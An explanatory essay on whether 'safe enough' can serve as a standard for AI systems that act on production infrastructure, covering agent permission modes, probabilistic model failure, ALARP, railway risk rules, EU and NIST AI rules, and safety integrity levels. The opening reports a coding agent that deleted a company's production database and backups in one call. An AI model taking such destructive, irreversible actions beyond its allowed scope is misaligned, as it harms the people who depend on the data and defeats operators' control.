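# Whether "safe enough" is an acceptable standard for AI systems that affect production infrastructure

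## How AI output reaches running infrastructure, and what "safe" means

Production infrastructure means the live systems that people depend on, from the database behind a booking website to the controllers of a chemical plant. AI systems now help to run it. Language models, which generate text and code, diagnose outages, draft configuration changes and, in some companies, issue commands to live servers. Other models, trained for a particular plant, adjust valves. Some of their output is wrong, and it can do damage quickly. In April 2026 a coding agent made a single call that deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental firms, according to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. "Safe enough" is the judgement that the risk remaining in such a system is acceptable. Whether that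 judgement can serve as a standard depends on how AI output reaches live systems, how it goes wrong there, and what engineers already mean by "safe".

### Software services and operational technology

Engineers who run software services, such as websites, payment systems and cloud databases, usually keep several copies of each service. They test changes on development and staging copies before changing the production copy, which customers use. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* explains that when production goes down, customers lose access and the company loses money.

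Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, wrote guidance on AI in OT with seven partner agencies. The guidance sorts equipment into the levels of the Purdue Model. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, the controllers of a single process at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and ordinary business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they detect early signs of equipment trouble. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. Recovery also differs between data and physical equipment, since an operator can often restore a deleted file from a copy but cannot restore a ruptured vessel that way.

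### Four routes from a model to a live system

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI only advises a human operator. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an AI agent (a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools) that investigates alarms for the team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant. In one case, the agent posted a diagnosis with supporting evidence 13 minutes and 35 seconds after an alarm fired, and the engineer on call read it and decided what to do. The agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT as a similar aid for operators in power grid control rooms. It combines language models with grid simulations to produce recommendations. Advice can still cause harm,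 because people act on it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a language model can invent a plausible but false reading of the situation, and conclude that such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT).

On the next route, the model writes code or configuration and a person approves it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a set-up in which an agent edits an application or the template that describes its servers. The agent saves the edit on a separate branch and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change. Once a developer has reviewed and merged it, an automated pipeline deploys the change to production.

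An agent can also perform write actions, which change a live system. Microsoft sells an operations agent for its Azure cloud that can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*. The agent can read a server's status without approval. Whether it needs approval to restart the server depends on a setting described in Microsoft's *Run modes*. In review mode, the agent proposes the restart and an administrator clicks "Approve" or "Deny", while in autonomous mode it restarts the server and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, but incident response plans default to autonomous mode, so administrators have to change the setting to follow the recommendation.

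In the remaining arrangement, the model is part of a control loop, continuously reading sensors and adjusting equipment. At ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, engineers trained a model on a simulator using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. For six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The model then controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits and with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks still active. Yokogawa (2022), which supplied the technology, reported 840 hours of autonomous control in the first field test, and ENEOS says the system has run for more than four years without model-related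 problems. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article, so this evidence comes from parties with an interest in the system's success.

These routes overlap. ENEOS moved one model from advice to closed-loop control, and an Azure administrator can make a similar change from a menu. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a blog post by a reliability engineer, treats an on-call agent as control-system automation, because operations work consists of taking control actions to keep a system healthy. On that view, a language model with permission to restart servers is more like a valve controller than a chatbot.

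### Why engineers call such a component probabilistic

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens j. The temperature, T, controls how evenly the probability spreads. Software then usually draws the next token at random from these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps, simplified so that each is a single token. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and T = 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with 0.202, asks a question with 0.142 and denies the request with 0.019. Lowering T to 0.5 cuts the probability of a denial to about 0.001.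 A service that handled a thousand such requests a day would still deny about one of them.

An agent's software parses the model's text into actions, so one different token can change which records a database query touches, whereas in a chatbot it may change only the wording. The agent then uses the query's result in its next step.

Hydari and Iqbal point out that the random draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an ordinary algorithm. Anyone who fixes its starting value (the seed), the model, the input, the settings and the numerical conditions will get the same output again. Customers of a hosted model rarely control all of these. The arithmetic can differ slightly depending on the hardware and the other requests the provider processes in the same batch. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities across several processors and batch sizes. Probabilities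 near 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied enough to change the generated text when the temperature was above zero.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software take the highest-scoring token every time, does not remove the variation either. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released up to mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each. They used temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it; reasoning models ran at their default settings. For each task they computed (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed, and an agent that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. Outcome consistency was low for all the models. (A high score would not mean the agent was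 right, since one that always fails also gets a 1.)

An agent's performance also depends on how a task is worded. Rabanser and colleagues gave the agents five paraphrases of each task, like "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Many models did worse on the paraphrases, though most coped well when the researchers deliberately broke tool connections.

Both effects stem from how developers make these models. Programmers write conventional software to a specification that testers can check it against, whereas a model learns its behaviour from data. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that engineers show a critical system to be correct largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is "seldom feasible for learned behaviours".

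Language models fail differently from conventional software and hardware. Let q(x) be the share of requests that have the form x, and f(x) the probability that the component fails on such a request. The overall failure rate is then the sum of q(x)·f(x) over all x. For a deterministic software bug, f(x) is 1 on the inputs that trigger it and 0 on the rest, and a programmer who finds the faulty line can bring it to 0 everywhere. For a worn relay, f depends on age and stress and hardly at all on the request's content, so engineers can estimate it from a population of similar relays. For a language model, f(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and there is no faulty line to repair. It also changes with the phrasing of the request and may change again when the provider updates the model.

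A failure rate measured on one mix of requests holds only for that mix. Duplication, the classic defence against random hardware faults, is much less effective for AI models, because two copies of one model learned from the same data and tend to fail on the same requests.

### Harm, hazard, risk and reliability

*Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety requirements into standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Software engineers tend to use "hazard" more narrowly, for a state of the system in which an accident can happen, and so does *Safety*, a chapter in a machine learning textbook. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is what remains after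 protective measures.

Suppose an AI agent is allowed to restart the servers of a hospital's appointment system. The hazard is having too few servers running to carry the load. The harm is patients missing treatment. Limiting the agent to restarting one server at a time reduces the risk. The residual risk includes another server failing during a restart.

The method for combining probability and severity is less settled than the definition suggests. *Definitions and Terminology* traces the usual method, the expected value of the severity, to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham De Moivre. Under this method, a frequent small loss and a rare enormous one count as equal if probability times severity is the same for both. Rabanser and colleagues multiply probability by severity in their safety score, but they leave that score out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well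 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a respectable average.

Definitions of "safety" also differ in which harms they cover. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the word only for physical safety, while the textbook chapter includes financial loss and stress. A cloud outage that injures nobody is therefore a safety matter under the textbook's definition but a reliability matter under the agencies' definition. Anyone who calls a cloud agent safe needs to specify which harms they mean.

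Reliability is the degree to which a component performs as specified, which is different from safety. *Safety* illustrates the difference with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. The more reliable tank can therefore be less safe. A tank with thinner, less reliable walls can be safe if it has a valve that releases gas early, because the pressure never gets high enough for a rupture to do much harm.

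Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has come from software failing to meet its specification. The faults were in the requirements for the software. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers of its automatic trim system, MCAS, had not dealt with how likely a single faulty sensor was or how dangerous it would be.

### Safety belongs to a system in its setting

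Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a machine's safety can be discussed only in relation to its environment, because that is where the hazards are. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

The same reasoning applies to a language model. A wrong conclusion from a model with read-only access wastes some of an engineer's time, provided the engineer notices the error, but the same conclusion can destroy a company's records if the model has permission to delete storage. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, so better test scores alone cannot establish that a deployment is safe, although they are part of the evidence. The textbook chapter advises designers to treat every model as an unreliable component and to ask what happens when it errs. ENEOS took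 much the same approach when it kept its interlocks.

### "Safe" already means safe enough

Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". It treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, but some regimes distinguish them, including the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). ISO/IEC (1990) already defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", so the current definition is not a recent loosening of standards.

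ISO/IEC add that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protection from all hazards. They advise drafters to avoid the adjective where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The engineering definition therefore doesn't support the objection that "safe enough" falls short of "safe", because under that definition every safe system carries some residual risk.

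Under this definition, however, somebody has to set the tolerable level of risk. ISO/IEC want that level to specify both the probability and the severity that are acceptable, and they want people to review it as technology and knowledge improve. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, describes intolerable risk as "defined case by case" in its *safety* entry (2023) on electrical energy storage.

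People use "safe enough" in two ways, and only the stronger one meets that demand. In the stronger use, the speaker can produce a criterion, evidence that the system meets it under stated conditions, and the name of a person who answers for the decision. The textbook chapter gives the example of a delivery robot, which people may accept as safe enough if its makers can show that accidents are rare and much less frequent than those human operators cause. In the weaker use, the speaker is only reporting an impression that the demonstrations went well, nothing bad has happened so far, and nothing very bad is likely to happen.

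Microsoft's advice to its Azure customers falls somewhere between the two. The company suggests watching the agent's proposals in review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to autonomous mode for the patterns that administrators consistently approve. Those approvals are some evidence of safety, but they show only that reviewers agreed with the actions, not that the actions were harmless. A few uneventful weeks also include few of the unusual conditions in which a restart does damage. The advice doesn't set a tolerable rate of wrong restarts or a limit on their severity. A team could set both, name an owner, and decide in advance what result would return the agent to review mode.

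Other people, including those who bear the risk, can check a written criterion against the record and dispute the number, though it may be far too lax. They can't do this with an experienced engineer's impression, even if it may well be correct.

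## Rules for deciding how much risk is tolerable

Any figure for tolerable risk needs to be justified. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring the figure from people's behaviour. Starr's article in *Science*, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, assumed that a society arrives by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of each established technology. If so, the death rate from an existing activity shows how much risk people will accept in return for its benefits. Starr measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure, and benefit in the money people spent on the activity or earned from it. For the same benefit, people appeared to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from things imposed on them, such as electricity supply. Accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the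 benefit.

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered current risks too high, which conflicts with the assumption in Starr's method that people accept the risks they live with. However, so few members of a single organisation can't represent a whole country.

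*Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff et al., 1981) argues that people never accept a risk by itself. They choose an option that carries it, and their choice depends on the alternatives and on who bears the harm. A risk that was reasonable last year can become unreasonable when a safer option becomes available at the same price. A company that lets an AI agent restart servers keeps the savings, while its customers bear part of the harm from outages.

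### ALARP and its three regions

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, draws on both ideas. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) takes a framework that began with nuclear power stations and extends it to all industries. The same concept is still central to the decisions of ONR, the British nuclear regulator. The framework divides risks into three regions, and for risks of death HSE marks the boundaries by the yearly probability that an activity kills a given person.

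| Region | Yearly risk of death | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | HSE rules the activity out, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE usually asks for nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

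HSE justifies the one-in-a-million boundary much as Starr would have, by comparing it with risks people already live with. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's annual risk of death is about 1 in 100 from all causes and around one in a million from electricity. The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers because others impose the risk on the public. This gap resembles Starr's but is much smaller than his factor of a thousand.

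HSE treats the risk of an accident that would kill 50 or more people at once as intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That limit is based on the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements and discussion in Parliament. Because the limit comes from a political decision about one place, HSE cautions that it may not suit different dangers, such as a burst dam.

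These limits seldom decide a case, because most activities fall in the tolerable region, where the ALARP duty applies. In 1999/2000, for example, construction workers in Britain had a 1 in 21,438 chance of dying at work, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. The ALARP test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner's death. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

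HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* contrasts this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure goes ahead only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP it goes ahead unless the company can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE also uses the phrase "safe enough" in this guidance, and explains it as meaning that the risk is ALARP. In symbols, the company may refuse a measure only if

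C / B > D, where B = Δp × H × T

C is the cost of the measure and B is its safety benefit. Δp is the reduction in the accident's yearly probability, H is the harm expressed in money, and T is the number of years. The disproportion factor, D, has no fixed value. According to HSE, its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

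Inspectors usually don't need to do calculations, because they can compare the company's precautions with recognised good practice. A new technology may not have its own recognised good practice. HSE then expects the company to follow whatever existing good practice applies, and to compare the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it. Most companies that give AI agents access to production are in this position.

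### A worked example

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* takes a chemical plant with a lifetime of 25 years. An explosion there could kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Analysts put its probability at 1 in 100,000 a year. At 2003 values, eliminating the risk is worth:

(20 × £1,336,800 + 40 × £207,200 + 100 × £20,500 + 200 × £300) × 0.00001 × 25 ≈ £9,283

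HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. If a shutdown system that removed the risk entirely cost £60,000, the ratio of cost to benefit would be 6.5, and the company would have to install it. If the system cost £150,000, the ratio would be 16, and the company could refuse.

However, the refusal depends on the estimate of 1 in 100,000, which no plant runs long enough to check against its own record. If the true probability were three times higher, the benefit would be about £27,850 and the ratio 5.4, so the company would have to buy the £150,000 system. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and does not find a refusal compelling when the ratio exceeds the limit by less than a factor of three.

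The sum may seem small for an accident that kills 20 people, because the calculation multiplies those deaths by the accident's probability, giving an expected one five-thousandth of a death a year. A larger disproportion factor only partly offsets this. The sum also depends on the value assigned to a death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* now gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury, in 2025 prices. At that value, the deaths alone come to £11,320, more than the entire older total.

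HSE doesn't let a company use a cost-benefit analysis like this one to justify an intolerable risk, or to avoid good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. The plant in the example easily passes the check for intolerable risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended the 50-death criterion to other accidents by making the permitted frequency inversely proportional to the number of deaths. For 20 deaths the limit is 1 in 2,000 a year, fifty times the plant's estimated risk.

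ALARP's main weakness is that it relies heavily on judgement. Two competent engineers can choose different disproportion factors and reach opposite conclusions, and neither can consider a precaution that nobody has thought of. The withdrawn guidance dealt with the problem of missed precautions by having operators list what more they could do and explain why they had not done it. An engineer can do the same for an AI agent without knowing its failure rate.

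### The two railway rules

A French rule for railways avoids putting a price on harm. Under *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB, "overall at least as good"), a new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces:

R(new) ≤ R(existing)

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), a European standard, covers a close variant alongside ALARP in a non-binding annex. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 352/2009* (2009), since replaced, allowed a similar argument, in which a railway could justify a significant change by comparing it with similar parts of the network. The railway could also follow a code of practice or estimate the risk explicitly.

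GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Because the old system has an accident record, nobody has to agree on an absolute limit. But *Is it safe enough?* (2014), a railway conference paper, points out that the rule assumes the present situation is safe. The rule also considers only overall harm, so it can allow a change that reduces the total while moving some of the harm onto people who were better off before. A technology that replaces nothing has no record to match, but an AI agent that takes over work from engineers can be compared with their error record, if the company has kept one.

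A comparison also needs a fixed baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how developers of the most advanced AI models increasingly assess "marginal risk", the risk a model adds relative to some baseline. That baseline may be human performance, the developer's previous model or a competitor's model. The paper warns that absolute risk can then rise unnoticed. If a developer dismissed a 5% increase as negligible at each release, risk would be 63% higher after ten releases. GAMAB, strictly applied, forbids any increase.

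The German railway rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), starts from a background death rate. In developed countries this rate is lowest among children aged 5 to 15, and the 1999 edition of the European railway standard put it at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system must not add noticeably to that figure. The standard assumed that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, and gave each an equal share:

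0.0002 / 20 = 0.00001, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year

Global Railway Review describes MEM as a limit on the risk to an individual user of the system. It is ten times stricter than HSE's limit for the public, but it does not require reducing the risk further once the limit is met. The share of one twentieth is a convention. Child mortality has fallen since 1999, so the same reasoning would now give a lower limit. MEM also does not account for benefits, so a hospital ventilator and a fairground ride would get the same allowance.

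### Fixed limits and cost-benefit comparison

MEM is one way to derive a fixed limit. Regulators can also set one directly. For American aviation, Ziosi and colleagues cite a ceiling of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Such limits give everyone the same minimum protection, and a large benefit to others cannot justify an exception. But HSE observes that they often lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, sometimes at disproportionate cost.

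The average risk can also be below the limit while some groups are badly exposed. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, which is within the broadly acceptable region. HSE acted anyway because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at much greater risk.

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of a single limit. The matrix plots probability against severity, with green cells for acceptable risks, red for unacceptable ones and yellow for those that must be mitigated if reasonably possible. *Is it safe enough?* notes that the organisation chooses the values along the edges. A company that labels one deleted database a year "unlikely" can move that risk from a red cell to a yellow one without changing its systems.

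In a cost-benefit comparison, decision-makers choose the option with the lowest expected cost, without setting a risk limit in advance. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* defends this approach on the ground that society has limited resources and competing demands on them. By this argument, using consistent values for preventing deaths and other harms would increase protection in some areas and reduce it where the benefits don't justify the cost.

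Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, applied the method to an AI model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. Three of the five authors have posts at HSE. They defined the risk of using a model as

R = Σ P(s) × P(o | s) × cost(o, s)

where s is the true state of the weld, o is the model's output, and the sum runs over every combination. They compared a human inspector, who costs £350 an image and in their example never errs, with a hybrid arrangement in which the model checks every image and refers the two most serious kinds of suspected defect to the inspector. On a sound weld the hybrid cost about £44. On a cracked weld it cost £3,441, against £1,350 for the inspector and the repair, because a crack that the model passes as sound can lead to an expensive failure. If every defect were a crack, the hybrid would be cheaper only where more than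 87.2% of welds were sound. The same model would therefore be the better choice on one construction site and the worse on another.

A clean test record doesn't rule out future errors. The model missed none of the 60 test welds with the defect called lack of penetration, but the researchers' statistical method still left about a 1 in 64 chance of passing such a weld as sound, which adds roughly £1,500 to its expected cost.

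Cost-benefit comparison permits any risk if the gains are large enough, even when one group gains and another suffers the harm. Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, and to harms that nobody can quantify. It is also more lenient than ALARP, though the two are easily confused. Di Francesco and colleagues calculated that further testing of the weld model would be worth up to £5,107 for 100 welds with lack of penetration. They place the ALARP point where testing costs more than it gains. HSE would first multiply the safety part of that gain by a disproportion factor, so the company might have to keep testing even if it cost well over £5,107.

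### Outages, lost data and money

Most cloud service failures kill nobody, so limits on the risk of death do not constrain them. ALARP still applies if the operator counts other losses instead of deaths. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 200 chance each year of destroying a customer database, which would cost £2 million. The expected loss is £10,000 a year. A backup that the agent cannot reach would prevent this loss but cost £25,000 a year, 2.5 times as much. The operator would reject the backup under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis but would have to install it under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3.

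British law can require a company to spend more on a precaution than its benefits are worth, in order to protect people's health and safety. A company that risks only its own money has no comparable reason to spend £25,000 to save £10,000. The case for spending more than the benefits are worth is much stronger when customers would bear the loss and had no say in the decision.

GAMAB transfers easily, since a company can compare downtime and data loss before and after it introduces an agent. It should compare the worst losses as well as the averages, because an agent that halves the number of short outages may add a small chance of losing everything. MEM hardly transfers at all, because it starts from a natural death rate and data has none. Only its last step, dividing a total risk allowance among the systems that draw on it, is useful.

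Two British financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, require banks, insurers and other large firms to identify their important business services. These are services whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. For each one, the firm must set an "impact tolerance", the maximum disruption it can tolerate, stated as a length of time and, where relevant, in other measures such as the number of customers affected. The rules took effect in March 2022, and firms had until the end of March 2025 to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

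A firm tests an impact tolerance by assuming that a disruption has happened and working out whether it can recover in time. The tolerance limits how bad a failure may become, unlike HSE's limits on how often a person may die. Because it doesn't depend on a probability, it suits AI agents, whose failure rates are hard to establish. A bank might set a tolerance of four hours' disruption to payments, with no loss of completed transactions. Before giving an agent write access to the payments database, the bank would delete a test copy and time the recovery. A similar exercise at PocketOS, the car rental software company, could have shown that its coding agent had access to the backups.

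Firms set their own tolerances, so a lax firm can choose a generous one, although supervisors can challenge it. Time is also a poor measure of some losses. A service can return within an hour with a month of records missing or, worse, subtly wrong. Because the rule doesn't limit frequency, a firm could have a three-hour outage every week and never exceed a four-hour tolerance. An operator that adopted the rule would also need a limit on how often failures occur.

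### What AI law and guidance require

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage risks so that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are "judged to be acceptable". Providers are the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. The article gives no numerical limit and no method for setting one. The provider judges what is acceptable and must document its risk management so that authorities can examine it.

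How far the provider must go before making that judgement was disputed. The European Commission's draft required it to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) objected that a vaguely defined state of the art would then determine how much risk society bears, and recommended ALARP as an established alternative. The final text requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", the wording the European Parliament had favoured. Read literally, that wording ignores cost. HSE gives the example that such a rule would require furniture makers to install the clean-room technology of a medicines factory.

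The Act's high-risk category covers only some of the AI systems that affect critical infrastructure. An AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, describe safety components as systems that protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Examples include systems for monitoring water pressure and for controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A coding agent that edits a cloud provider's server configuration can cause a large outage without being a safety component in this sense, so the duty to judge its residual risk may not apply.

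Under the 2024 text of the Act, these infrastructure systems must comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing compliance to 2 December 2027 at the latest for infrastructure and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Operators should check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date, because the original one may no longer apply.

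The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. NIST expects tolerances to vary with the use and to come from laws, industry norms and the organisation's own priorities. However, it says that if severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until people can manage the risk.

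NIST has good reason not to set a single risk tolerance, since no one level would make sense for both a spam filter and a reactor controller. But this means two companies can follow the framework faithfully and run very different risks with the same agent. Customers can't tell how much risk a company accepts unless it publishes its tolerance.

### Why model developers use capability thresholds

Companies that build the most advanced models mostly set capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is the maximum acceptable probability of a given harm.

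*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains the preference for capability thresholds by what developers can measure. They can test a model's abilities before release, but to estimate the probability of a catastrophe they would also need to know who will try to misuse the model, with what resources and against what defences, and they have no accident record to work from. The paper regards risk thresholds as a more principled basis for decisions and capability thresholds as a more practical one. It recommends that companies first define tolerable risk, use that definition to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds in day-to-day decisions.

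*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in a conventional risk assessment would appear to be infinite. It proposes ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) as a way to ease this problem. But ALARP's cost-benefit comparison doesn't help on its own. If the benefit of reducing the risk is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to it, and the developer would have to adopt every available precaution, including not building the model. The developer could still use the other parts of ALARP by following good practice and setting an upper limit on probability.

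Ziosi and colleagues describe the drawbacks of using capabilities as a proxy for risk. A capability shows that harm is possible, but often omits the context that determines how likely and how serious that harm is. Developers also find it harder to justify and calibrate safeguards when they no longer tie them to a concrete accident. Some risks, such as those to fundamental rights, may not appear in performance tests at all. More recent proposals try to reconnect capabilities to risk through scenarios and quantitative risk tiers.

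The harm a model can do to production infrastructure depends largely on its permissions, which capability thresholds leave out. A developer may find that a model is well below every threshold for catastrophic misuse and release it with ordinary safeguards, even though it could take down a hospital's appointment system by mistake. The hospital still has to set its own limit for such outages.

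## Failure-rate targets and integrity levels in safety engineering

A limit on tolerable risk sets how often a harm may happen. To build a controller that meets this limit, engineers first have to work out which failures could cause the harm and how rare each must be. Bloomfield and Rushby summarize the usual process for critical systems in eight steps. An autopilot that holds an airliner at a chosen altitude illustrates them.

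1. Engineers describe the environment: the aircraft's aerodynamics, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors, including how and how often each sensor fails.
2. They write the system requirements, which state what effect the autopilot should have on that environment. It might have to keep the aircraft within 100 feet of the chosen altitude.
3. In the hazard analysis, they look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the autopilot pitching the nose down without a command.
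4. They write safety requirements, which constrain the system and set acceptable failure rates. For example, no single fault may cause a catastrophic pitch-down.
5. They validate the requirements by checking that these deal with every hazard. A precaution can create a new hazard, as when a fire suppression system in the electronics bay itself fails, so they repeat the analysis until it settles.
6. They write the system specification, which describes how the autopilot works, including which sensors it reads and how far it may move the control surfaces.
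7. Programmers implement the specification, and verifiers check that the specification and the code satisfy the safety requirements. For more critical functions, the verifiers must be more independent of the programmers.
8. The team assembles an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the autopilot is safe enough to enter service.

Verification has an excellent record in aviation, even though it consists mainly of code reviews, automated source-code checks and testing, with very little mathematical proof. Accidents like those of the Boeing 737 MAX reflect failures in requirements validation, which may result from earlier mistakes in describing the environment or identifying hazards.

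*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes two more such accidents, in both of which the software met its requirements. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. The requirements allowed the ground spoilers and thrust reversers to deploy only when both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight, which delayed them. In 2007 another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo. One thrust reverser was out of order, and the pilot pulled only the other engine's lever into reverse. The requirements allowed reverse thrust only if both levers were at idle or in reverse.

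A team that works only on an AI agent's accuracy is addressing the kind of problem that has caused the fewest accidents in aviation. An agent that correctly follows a bad instruction, such as restarting every server that responds slowly, can take down a service at its busiest hour. But aviation's verification record comes from software that people wrote and could read, so verification may not work as well for a learned component.

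### From a tolerable risk to an integrity level

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, for example by closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. The standard grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and each level has two ranges of target failure rates.

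| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The rate per demand applies to functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown. The hourly rate applies to functions that act often or all the time. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year, so they agree for a function that has to act about once a year.

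For a shutdown system, engineers can get the required level by division:

permitted probability of failure on demand = tolerable accidents per year / demands per year

Suppose a plant's owner will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years, and the pressure rises dangerously once in five years. The shutdown system may then fail on at most 0.00005 / 0.2 = 0.00025 of demands, or one in 4,000, which is SIL 3. If the plant adds a relief valve that deals with nine out of ten pressure rises, the shutdown system may fail on one demand in 400, and SIL 2 is enough. Now suppose that, without the relief valve, the owner installs an AI controller that runs the process closer to its limits, and the pressure rises dangerously once a year. The shutdown system may then fail on only one demand in 20,000, so the AI controller has raised the requirement to SIL 4 even though it is not part of the safety function.

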